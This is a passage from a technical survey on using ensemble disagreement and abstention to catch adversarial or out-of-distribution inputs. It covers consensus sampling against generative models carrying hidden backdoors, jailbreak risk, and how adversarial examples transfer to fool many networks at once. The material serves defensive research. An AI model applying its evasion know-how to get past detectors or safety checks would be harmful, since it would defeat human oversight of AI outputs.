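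A fixed ensemble can miss such a cluster. Suppose inputs are positive only inside some unknown interval, and all 100,000 training inputs are negative. The attacker puts 5,000 test inputs into a narrow gap between training inputs, inside the true interval. A rule that is positive only in that gap fits the training data perfectly and differs from "always negative" on 5% of the batch, so Rejectron, with ε at 2.7%, rejects the gap. Five neural networks trained on the same data would most likely all answer "negative" everywhere, so their disagreement would be zero.

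Rejectron trains its alternative rules to disagree with *h*, and it does so after the attacker has chosen the inputs. Ensemble members differ by chance, and they are fixed before the attacker starts to search for inputs on which they agree. Retraining an ensemble from new random starts for each batch would give it only part of Rejectron's advantage, because the new members would still not be trained to disagree.

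The theorem guarantees little for neural networks, however. Their VC dimension is usually at least comparable to the number of weights, which often exceeds the number of training inputs, and the bound is then above 100%. A class that flexible can also fit the training data while disagreeing with *h* almost anywhere, so the search could reject nearly every new input. And if even the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η, which is on the order of 10% when η is 1%.

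### Declining one input at a time

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case. In each round, the attacker either injects any input they want or lets the learner receive a clean one drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner predicts a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. A wrong prediction counts against the learner on any input, but an abstention counts only on a clean one. The learner never finds out which inputs the attacker injected.

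Learning a threshold on the line from 0 to 1 shows why abstention helps. If the learner has seen a negative input at 0.3 and a positive one at 0.6, the true threshold must lie between them. An attacker can keep choosing inputs from this gap, ever closer to the true threshold, and a learner that has to predict can be wrong in a constant fraction of rounds. Abstaining in the gap avoids all of these errors. Clean inputs narrow the gap over time, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions over *T* rounds is at most 2 log *T*, or about 28 over a million rounds.

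The threshold learner follows the unanimity principle, which is far too cautious for slightly richer classes. Suppose positive inputs can lie in two separate intervals, but clean inputs almost never fall in the second. For nearly any new input, some rule that fits the data places the second interval around it, so the learner abstains almost everywhere. Goel and colleagues suggest a bolder learner that predicts positive between two neighbouring positives, predicts negative between two neighbouring negatives, and abstains otherwise. Each error reveals an interval the learner did not know about. With *d* intervals, it makes at most *d* errors and 2*d* log *T* wrongful abstentions.

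Their general algorithm extends this idea to a broader measure of disagreement. A set of rules shatters *k* inputs if it can label them in all $2^k$ ways. Let $\rho_k$ be the probability that the rules that still fit the data shatter *k* fresh clean inputs. For *k* = 1, this is the probability that the rules disagree on a clean input. The algorithm starts at *k* = *d* and, for each new input, calculates what $\rho_k$ would become under each of the two labels. If $\rho_k$ would keep at least 60% of its current value under both labels, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave $\rho_k$ larger.

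If the prediction is wrong, $\rho_k$ falls to at most 60% of its previous value, so the number of errors is limited. Once $\rho_k$ drops below $T^{-k}$, the algorithm moves down to *k* − 1, and at *k* = 1 it simply abstains whenever the remaining rules disagree. It seldom abstains on clean inputs, because for most of them at least one label would reduce $\rho_k$ sharply. In expectation, it makes at most $d^2 \log T$ errors and $6d$ wrongful abstentions. For a class with VC dimension 2 and a million rounds, these bounds are about 55 errors and 12 wrongful abstentions, however many inputs the attacker injects.

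To calculate $\rho_k$, the learner has to know the distribution of clean inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes that requirement, but its bounds are much weaker. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, makes on the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ errors and $d^2 \log^{5/3}(T)\,T^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions, where the designer picks α between 0 and 1/3. If the constant hidden in the abstention bound is about 1, then for *d* = 2 and a million rounds the bound exceeds a million for every allowed α, so it doesn't rule out a wrongful abstention in every round.

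Some of this loss is unavoidable. Yu and Blanchard describe a class with VC dimension 1 where, for any learner that does not know the clean distribution, some attacker can force an expected $T^{\alpha}/32$ errors or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ wrongful abstentions over $T$ rounds. With α at 1/2 and a million rounds, the learner should expect at least 31 errors or 500 wrongful abstentions. When the learner knows the distribution, the bounds of Goel and colleagues are about 14 errors and 6 wrongful abstentions.

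The general bound for AbstainBoost also assumes that the attacker fixes all injected inputs in advance. An attacker who probes a deployed detector reacts to its answers. This kind of attacker is harder to defend against because they can interfere with the statistics the learner collects. Yu and Blanchard obtained a similar guarantee against such attackers for linear classifiers and other classes with enough structure. Whether that guarantee holds for every class of finite VC dimension is an open question.

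### Consensus sampling

Generative models raise a different problem, because a prompt can have many acceptable answers and people may be unable to recognise an unacceptable one. For example, a program can contain a vulnerability that no inspection reveals. In consensus sampling, Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities that several models assign to an output instead of inspecting the output itself. A program that looks fine is still suspect if one model is much more likely than the others to produce it.

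The method takes *k* models, a number *s* of them that the designer assumes to be safe, and a limit of *R* rounds. In each round, it picks a model at random, draws an output *y* from it, and ranks the probabilities that the *k* models give to *y* from smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$. It returns *y* with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)},$$

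which is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities divided by the average of them all. If it has returned nothing after *R* rounds, it abstains.

Suppose two models both have *s* = 1. Model 1 is safe, and Model 2 has a hidden tendency to write a program with a backdoor.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it once drawn | Chance of returning it in one round |
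|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe program A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| Safe program B | 0.399999 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Backdoored program C | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 |

Sampling from a randomly chosen model would produce the backdoor a quarter of the time. Consensus sampling with five rounds returns it in about two runs per million and abstains in about 3% of runs. When *s* is 1, the chance of returning a given output in a single round equals the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it, as under the Bayesian minimum rule. Adding rounds makes abstention rarer but makes the unsafe output more likely to be returned.

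Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest *s* models. In the example, the bound is five in a million. In one round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed its average probability under the safest *s* models. Summing over the unsafe outputs and the *R* rounds gives the bound. The bound holds even if nobody knows which models are safe or can define an unsafe output.

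How often the method abstains depends on how much the models overlap. Let *Z* be the chance of returning anything in one round, which is about 0.5 in the example. The probability of abstaining after *R* rounds is $(1-Z)^R$. If Model 2 put all its probability on program C, *Z* would fall to one in a million, so one compromised model out of two can make the method abstain almost every time. A safe majority prevents this if its members overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the abstention rate is at most $0.9^R$, or about 12% after 20 rounds. But even benign language models may overlap very little, and their overlap can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer.

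In a small test by Kalai and colleagues, the image model Janus-Pro-7B served as two ordinary sources, and a third source hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The setup also favoured consensus sampling, because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third gave all its probability to its own image.

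If fewer than *s* models are safe, the theorem still holds, but the bound may be too high to be useful. Suppose there are three models and *s* = 2, but only one model is safe and each of the others gives program C a probability of 0.5. The average of the two smallest probabilities is then about 0.25, so a single round returns the backdoor about a quarter of the time. With four rounds, the bound reaches 100%. The method can therefore return a fault that several models share, much as a disagreement detector accepts an error that all its models make.

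The safe models must also be extremely safe. Adam Kalai said when presenting his team's work in November 2025 that current models might have something like a 5% chance of falling to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Multiplying that risk by 10 makes the guarantee useless. The theorem holds separately for each prompt, but an attacker can search for a prompt on which the risk is high for every model. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider the method more promising against backdoors, which an attacker would have to plant in more than *k* − *s* models, than against jailbreaks that work on many models at once.

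*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes a variant that always answers. If every round fails, the variant chooses among the candidates it has rejected. The paper reports better safety and usefulness in experiments, but its proof treats the chance that all rounds fail as negligible, which is wrong when the models' overlap is tiny. For example, two safe models might almost always write programs A and B respectively and each write C one time in a million, while a third model always writes C. Consensus sampling would nearly always abstain here, but after five rounds the variant would return C about 87% of the time, because C is the only program that all three models could write.

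### What a good detector would imply

When the attacker can make only small changes to an input, the option to reject helps less than one might expect. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) showed how to convert any robust detector into a robust classifier that never rejects. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on an input *x* at distance epsilon if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered version within epsilon, either gives the correct label or rejects.

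Tramèr turns a detector that is robust within distance epsilon into a classifier that is robust within epsilon/2. Given a possibly altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and keeps its label if it returns one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within epsilon/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts and outputs that input's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

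Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most epsilon/2, to $\hat{x}$. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because *x* itself is accepted and lies within epsilon/2 of $\hat{x}$. Any input the search finds is also within epsilon/2 of $\hat{x}$, and therefore within epsilon of *x*. The detector never accepts an input that close to *x* with a wrong label, so the classifier's answer is correct. For the same geometric reason, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

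For a neural network, the search is an intractable optimisation problem, so nobody would use this classifier in practice, but its construction is explicit and needs no further training data. Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at epsilon/2, one can build an equally inefficient detector for epsilon by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled neighbour within epsilon/2. If computation is unlimited, the option to reject at most doubles the perturbation budget that a defence can withstand.

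The reduction lets researchers check a detector's claimed robustness against the more mature research on robust classifiers. A detector's accuracy under attack is at least 100% minus the sum of its rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors. For one detector tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, the reported rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies at least 56% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4. By Tramèr's theorem, a computationally inefficient classifier could then reach 56% at a budget of 2, where the best classifier he knew of reached 10%. The paper introducing the detector also claimed robustness on handwritten digits at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often turn one digit into another.

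Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. Later attacks broke several of the detectors, including some of the ten that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed. The check requires error rates at a definite threshold, so it can't be applied to a paper that reports only an AUROC.

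A large claimed gain from detection could still be true if extra computation at test time can greatly increase robustness. Tramèr thinks this unlikely, because the limit on robust classifiers seems to be a shortage of data. Training against attacks on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. For one artificial task, theorists have also proved that more robustness requires more data, regardless of computing power. Defences with proofs of robustness also fit the predicted factor of two. The best such classifier he cites had a proven accuracy of 39% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and the best detector had 37% at 8/255.

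A deep ensemble that rejects inputs on which its members disagree is a detector in this sense, so the same check applies however many members it has. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies that an inefficient classifier could reach 90% at 4/255, where the best result on CIFAR-10 in 2021 was about 79% without extra training data. The theorem does not cover adversarial patches as they are usually measured, by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, because that measure does not obey the triangle inequality that the proof requires. The proof also requires a clean original near the altered input, so the theorem places no limit on how well an ensemble might detect OOD inputs that an attacker builds from scratch.

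## Benchmarks without an attacker

Theory does not establish how well a real ensemble recognises OOD inputs, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, in which no attacker optimises the inputs. Ensembles usually do well on these benchmarks, but they are often only slightly better than methods that need less compute, and sometimes they are worse.

### The early evaluations

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on NotMNIST, a set of letters in the same image format, where predictions should be uncertain. They compared the ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with a random share of its units switched off and treats the runs as members. As the number of members grew, predictive entropy on the letters rose much faster for the ensembles than for dropout, whose predictions for some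 letters remained almost certain. Networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed digits, and tested on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, presumably because it looks like a 1. This kind of blind spot can therefore occur in an ordinary test set.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moving from one network to five reduced the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and moving to ten reduced it only to 18.7%. The recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, meant to smooth the predictions. This step added a copy of each training input shifted by 1% of the input range in the direction that raises the loss. It helped on MNIST at every ensemble size, but on SVHN the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

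Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) later published a much larger study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, comparing ten-member ensembles with six alternatives on images, newsgroup posts, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, at five intensities each. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results across these 80 distorted versions of the test set. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so if a model assigns 80% confidence to its predictions and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 0.10. Lower is better for both.

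| Method | Brier score, median | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling corrects a network's overall confidence by dividing its raw outputs by one constant, tuned on held-out data. Variational inference learns a distribution over weights instead of a single value for each. The ensemble had the best Brier score, and its advantage in calibration was clearest on the versions where calibration was worst. Results on ImageNet were similar, with an upper-quartile calibration error of 0.053 for the ensemble, 0.109 for dropout and 0.164 for a single network. Five members were enough for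 most of the gain.

No method kept its calibration as the distortions grew stronger. The ensemble's calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.031 at the lower quartile to 0.110 at the upper quartile. Good calibration on the ordinary test set did not usually carry over to shifted data.

The DNA task was harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mix that included sixty unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but even without an attacker, they were right on less than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence.

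### Where ensembles lose

The ensemble did not always do best in the same study. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but did far better than the ensemble on strongly rotated or shifted ones, and it was the most uncertain about NotMNIST letters. This ranking did not hold on the other datasets, and the method was hard to train on larger problems. In the advertising task, the researchers simulated change by replacing categories at random. Once they replaced more than 60% of them, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble. The ensemble's median calibration error on this task was 0.100, no better than a single network's 0.097.

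A deeper objection concerns the role of disagreement itself. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measured uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p(c)^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(c)\big]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}.$$

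If all five members give class A a probability of 0.6, the total uncertainty is 0.48 and none of it comes from disagreement. If three give it 0.99 and two give it 0.01, the total is again 0.48, but 0.46 of it comes from disagreement.

Abe and colleagues tested thirteen five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as the usual explanation of ensembles predicts. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, however, disagreement was nearly the same whether the image was familiar or shifted. The extra disagreement on shifted images therefore accompanied higher uncertainty in the individual networks. The shifted images still belonged to the training classes, so the finding may not extend to images from new classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. But it gives no reason to expect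 disagreement to stay high on an input that makes every member confident.

By the same algebra, the ensemble's Brier score on any input equals its members' average Brier score minus the disagreement term. This is an identity, so it also holds on attacked inputs. When all the members make the same wrong prediction, the disagreement is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

A bigger network may offer the same benefits as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues found that one wide network and an ensemble of four smaller ones had almost the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, and that both tended to improve predictions on the same images. Across many architectures, ensembles performed about as well on shifted data as single networks that matched them on unshifted data. Ovadia and colleagues had earlier found that doubling a network's width did not help under medium or strong distortion. Both results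 can hold if the doubled network still performed worse than the ensemble on undistorted images, since Abe and colleagues compared models of similar performance.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Gillis and Trappenberg's July 2026 review still gives deep ensembles the top rating for both calibration and OOD detection. But it cites benchmarks from 2019 and 2020 for that rating, and its scale uses deep ensembles as a reference point. Three single-network methods also receive the top rating for OOD detection. They measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data instead of relying on disagreement between networks, but their reliability depends on the architecture and training. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that their ratings combine studies with different datasets and models.

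An ensemble of *M* networks takes *M* times as much computation to train as a single network. The review attributes much of the ensemble's apparent advantage to this extra computation and recommends comparing methods at matched compute. It adds that the advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) report recent numbers on this second point in *Torch-Uncertainty*. They trained a vision transformer, a common type of image model, three times on ImageNet with different random seeds and combined the three models into an ensemble. Far-OOD images differ clearly from the training classes, while near-OOD images resemble them. The last column gives the share of ordinary test images that a system can answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong.

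| Method | Accuracy (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Answered at 5% error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.67 | 90.75 | 77.96 | 64.15 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 80.67 | 90.44 | 77.72 | 64.20 |
| Ensemble of three | 82.19 | 92.05 | 78.76 | 67.58 |
| Ensemble of three, temperature-scaled | 82.19 | 91.18 | 77.99 | 67.92 |

Scaling both models reduces the ensemble's lead in near-OOD detection from 0.80 points to 0.27, which is small enough that another set of random seeds might reverse it. The far-OOD lead falls from 1.30 points to 0.74. Scaling also lowers the ensemble's calibration error from 0.03 to 0.01, which the single network reaches without scaling, so the setting with the best calibration does not give the best OOD detection.

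The gain in the last column remains after scaling. The ensemble can answer nearly four more images in every hundred at the same error rate, which benefits a system that passes difficult cases to people. Near-OOD detection is still poor in absolute terms, with a false-positive rate at 95% detection of 61.7% for the unscaled ensemble and 63.1% for the single network.

Lafage and colleagues also tested methods that label every pixel of a driving scene, using four members per ensemble. The deep ensemble produced the most accurate labels and the best AUROC, 84.0% against 81.3% for a single network. But its calibration error was three times as high, 1.58% against 0.51%, which they attribute to data augmentation. At 95% detection, its false-positive rate was 51.4%, higher than that of three methods that need less computation.

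Monte Carlo dropout reached 49.3% and Masksembles, which switches off fixed groups of units, reached 48.4%. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, had the lowest and therefore best figure, 48.0%, although it was the least accurate at labelling pixels. Gillis and Trappenberg, however, rate BatchEnsemble near or below the simplest baseline for OOD detection, because its members behave almost identically. A method's rank can evidently change with the task and the metric, so a benchmark is most informative when it resembles the intended use.

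### Average error and worst-case error

All of these results are averages over a fixed test set. Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 when the system fails on input *x*, by accepting something it should reject or by returning a wrong label with confidence, and 0 otherwise. A benchmark estimates the average error on the left, while the success of an ideal attacker is the worst-case error on the right:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i), \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(x')\Big].$$

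Here *D* is the source of the *n* test inputs, and $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of *x*, such as every image within the perturbation budget. If the attacker may submit anything, a single failure on any input makes the worst-case error 100%. Since $S(x)$ includes *x*, the worst-case error cannot be lower than the average error. A bad benchmark result is therefore also evidence against robustness under attack, but a good one does not rule out a worst-case error of 100%.

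The average is the right measure when failures arise without regard to the detector. Blur from a camera drifting out of focus is not chosen to make the ensemble members agree, so tests on blurred images give useful evidence of how the detector will handle it. The same applies to a noisy sensor, a gradual change in the mix of cases, or a queue in which people review whatever the system declines. The estimate still depends on whether the test resembles the real change. Results on blur do not establish performance in fog, and the DNA task shows how poor an ensemble's confidence can be on classes it has never seen.

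Even an adversary who cannot optimise anything benefits from repeated attempts. Suppose a detector misses 2% of OOD inputs, drawn independently. The chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87,$$

and 35 attempts are enough for a better-than-even chance. A perfect score does not remove the problem. If a detector catches all of 10,000 random test inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, someone who submitted another 10,000 random inputs would get three through on average.

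An attacker with gradients does not need to rely on chance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and moving each up or down by $\epsilon$ gives $2^{3072}$ possible changes, or roughly $10^{925}$. Random testing can cover almost none of these, but a gradient gives the direction to move each number. In a simple model, the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with weights that all have the same size $w$ but differ in sign. Changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically move the score by about $\epsilon w\sqrt{3072}$, or $55\,\epsilon w$. Changes that all follow the gradient move it by $3{,}072\,\epsilon w$, about 55 times as much. A detector that withstands random noise may therefore still fail against a directed change of the same size.

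Several members make the attacker's task harder, but less so than one might expect. Suppose five such models have unrelated signs, and the attacker moves each number in the direction that most of them favour. Each model is in the majority 11 times out of 16 on average, so its score moves 37.5% as far as it would under an attack on that model alone. All five scores move this far at once, about 21 times as far as random noise would typically move them. Real networks are not weighted sums, and members trained on the same data are probably related, so only measurements on trained networks can show how far a single change moves them all.

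## Measurements of transfer: why one input can fool many members

To measure how closely two networks' errors are related, researchers build an adversarial example on one network, the source model, and give it to the other, the target model. The example has transferred if the target model also makes an error. The target model is also called the held-out model, which avoids confusion with the target class of a targeted attack.

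An untargeted attack transfers if the held-out model makes any error, while a targeted attack transfers only if the held-out model outputs the class the attacker chose. Targeted transfer is the more informative measure for a disagreement detector. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) notes that researchers consider untargeted transfer easy, because an example can push different networks' features in unrelated directions.

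Transfer rates also depend on which examples are included in the calculation. Suppose an attack fools the source network on 50 of 100 images, and 30 of those 50 also fool the target network. The transfer rate is 30% of all images but 60% of the examples that fooled the source.

An attacker who knows every member of an ensemble doesn't need transfer, because they can optimise against all the members at once. Measuring transfer still shows how much an attack that fools some members already helps to fool another. Transfer also matters when the defender keeps some members secret.

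### Fooling a network the attacker never used

Liu, Chen and colleagues made the classic measurements in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They took five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and assigned each photograph a target class far in meaning from the true one. They first attacked one network at a time. Then they attacked four together by maximising the logarithm of their average probability for the target class, and tested the resulting images on the fifth.

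| Held-out network | Untargeted, one source (%) | Untargeted, four sources (%) | Targeted, one source (%) | Targeted, four sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81 | 100 | 1–4 | 38 |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87 | 99 | 1–2 | 43 |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83 | 98 | 0–3 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 79–81 | 94 | 1–2 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95 | 95 | 1 | 11 |

An image built to fool one network usually made another network misclassify it, but rarely as the class the attacker had chosen. Building the image on four networks raised the targeted success rate to between 11% and 46%. The targeted images in the last column were more distorted, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with 23 for images built on one network. The extra distortion probably doesn't explain the higher success rate, because Liu and colleagues found that larger distortions did not help targeted images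 built on one network. Random noise never produced the target class.

The attack did not always fool the four source networks either. Each output the target class on between 63% and 99% of the images. The average probability of the target class can be high even when one member predicts a different class. The results give each network's rate separately, so they don't show how often all four predicted the same wrong class.

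The researchers also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classifier whose training data and architecture they did not know. Of the targeted images built on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the target. For the images built on VGG-16 alone, the rates were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged the labels by eye because Clarifai used a different set of classes.

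### Gradients, shared directions and fragile features

One explanation for transfer is that networks trained on similar data have aligned gradients, so a step that raises one network's loss also raises another's. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) found that models with more similar architectures have more similar gradients. The gradients of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, differ greatly from those of vision transformers, which divide it into patches.

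However, gradient alignment at the starting image cannot fully explain transfer. Liu and colleagues found that most untargeted examples transferred between their five networks even though the networks' gradients were almost orthogonal. They then mapped each network's predictions on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random direction. The boundaries of the correctly labelled region aligned well across the networks and were closer to the photograph along the gradient than along the random direction. For all three ResNets, the first wrong label along the gradient was "orange".

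The map also suggests why some examples don't transfer. Inside the region that VGG-16 classified correctly was a small area that it misclassified and the other networks did not, so an attack that stopped there would fool only VGG-16.

According to *TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles to resist transfer, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied the subspace of adversarial examples that makes transfer possible. They showed that the probability of transfer is above zero but did not quantify it. Two networks can share adversarial directions without having the same gradient, because the gradient is only the steepest direction at one point and an attacker can use any direction that works on both.

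Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offered a reason why networks would share these directions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) summarises it as a distinction between robust features, which people can recognise and small noise barely affects, and non-robust features, which predict the label well but look meaningless and change under slight noise. Networks learn non-robust features because these improve accuracy, and networks trained independently on the same dataset tend to learn similar ones. If several networks associate the same faint pattern with ships, adding it to a photograph of a car pushes them all towards the same wrong answer. Starting from different random weights does not remove the pattern from the data, so this explanation predicts unanimous errors in an ordinary deep ensemble.

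### What a shared direction costs the attacker

The following derivation for linear members shows how their similarity affects the perturbation size an attacker needs, though trained networks need not follow this simplified model. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ linear members with unit weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and every pair of vectors has the same cosine $\rho$. Each member has a margin $m$, so a change $\delta$ to the input fools member $i$ when $w_i \cdot \delta \ge m$. The attacker wants the shortest $\delta$ that fools every member.

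1. Let $s$ be the sum of the weight vectors. Its squared length is $M + M(M-1)\rho$, or $M(1+(M-1)\rho)$.
2. Adding the $M$ conditions gives $s \cdot \delta \ge Mm$.
3. Since $s \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|s\|\,\|\delta\|$, the length of $\delta$ is at least $Mm/\|s\|$.
4. A change along $s$ achieves this minimum, because it moves every member's score by the same amount.

The smallest common $\ell_2$ perturbation is therefore

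$$\|\delta\|_2 = m\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}}.$$

The table gives the square-root factor, which is how many times further the attacker must move the input than for a single member.

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.89 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.63 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 3.03 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Upper limit | none | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1 |

For any positive ρ, the factor cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, however many members the defender adds. At a cosine of 0.5, going from five members to 100 raises the required perturbation by only 9%. If $m$ is instead the distance at which a member becomes confidently wrong, the same factor describes how much larger the perturbation must be to cause a confident unanimous error.

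The linear model can also reconcile nearly orthogonal gradients with frequent transfer. A change along one member's weight vector fools a second member once its length reaches $m/\rho$, or $10m$ when ρ is 0.1. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, changes with a root-mean-square size below 2 could fool the source model but did not transfer well, while changes of about 23 usually transferred. The larger changes were more than 11 times the size, so a cosine of about 0.09 would be enough for transfer in the linear model. Real networks are not linear over such distances, so this shows only that a small cosine is compatible with transfer.

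Using several sources helps in the same way. If the held-out member also has a cosine of 0.1 with each source, the attacker needs a length of $10m$ with one source, $5.7m$ with four and $3.4m$ with 64. Each additional source helps less, and the length never falls below $m/\sqrt{\rho}$, or about $3.2m$.

### Training members to fail differently

If shared features cause transfer, training members to use different features should reduce it. DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains each member to resist the patterns that fool the others. For example, given photographs of a ship and a car, it alters the ship photograph within a small limit until one of member A's hidden layers responds as it would to the car. The result still looks like a ship but contains features that A associates with cars. DVERGE then trains member B to label this image a ship, and the members take turns in both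 roles. This training still allows B to rely on fragile features, as long as they differ from A's.

Yang and colleagues tested ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10, with untargeted attacks limited to about 8/255 of the pixel range. When the ensemble was trained with their method, DVERGE, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The rate was 60–70% for ADP, an earlier method that makes members differ in the probabilities they give to classes other than their top choice. With GAL, which trains the members' gradients to point in different directions, more than 80% of attacks transferred between two of the three members. DVERGE ensembles also became more robust as they grew from three members to eight.

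This looks like strong support for the shared-feature explanation, but low transfer did not make the ensemble secure. Yang and colleagues describe its robustness against white-box attacks as still quite low. The linear illustration suggests why. At ρ = 0, an attack on one member never transfers to another, however large the change, yet a change 2.24 times the single-member distance can fool all five. A low transfer rate between members does not rule out an input that fools them all, so a defender has to test the ensemble with a joint attack.

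Adding adversarial training improved white-box robustness. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination was more accurate on clean images and resisted transferred attacks better, but it was weaker against large white-box perturbations. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that learns more robust features has less room for diverse fragile ones.

### The TRS bound

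*TRS* gives a theorem on when two members can be fooled together. For two networks $F$ and $G$ and a targeted attack within an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the probability that both classify the original correctly and both output the attacker's class on the altered input is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on clean data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either network has for the target class on any clean input. $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $\bar S$ is the highest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients at any input. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast a gradient can change as the input moves. The theorem requires both networks to be $\beta$-smooth and the budget to be small enough for the denominator to be positive.

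The square root containing $\bar S$ is the reciprocal of the two-member factor in the linear illustration. A perturbation can align well with both gradients only if the gradients align with each other. The $\beta\epsilon^2$ term accounts for changes in the gradients' directions as the input moves, which the linear model omits.

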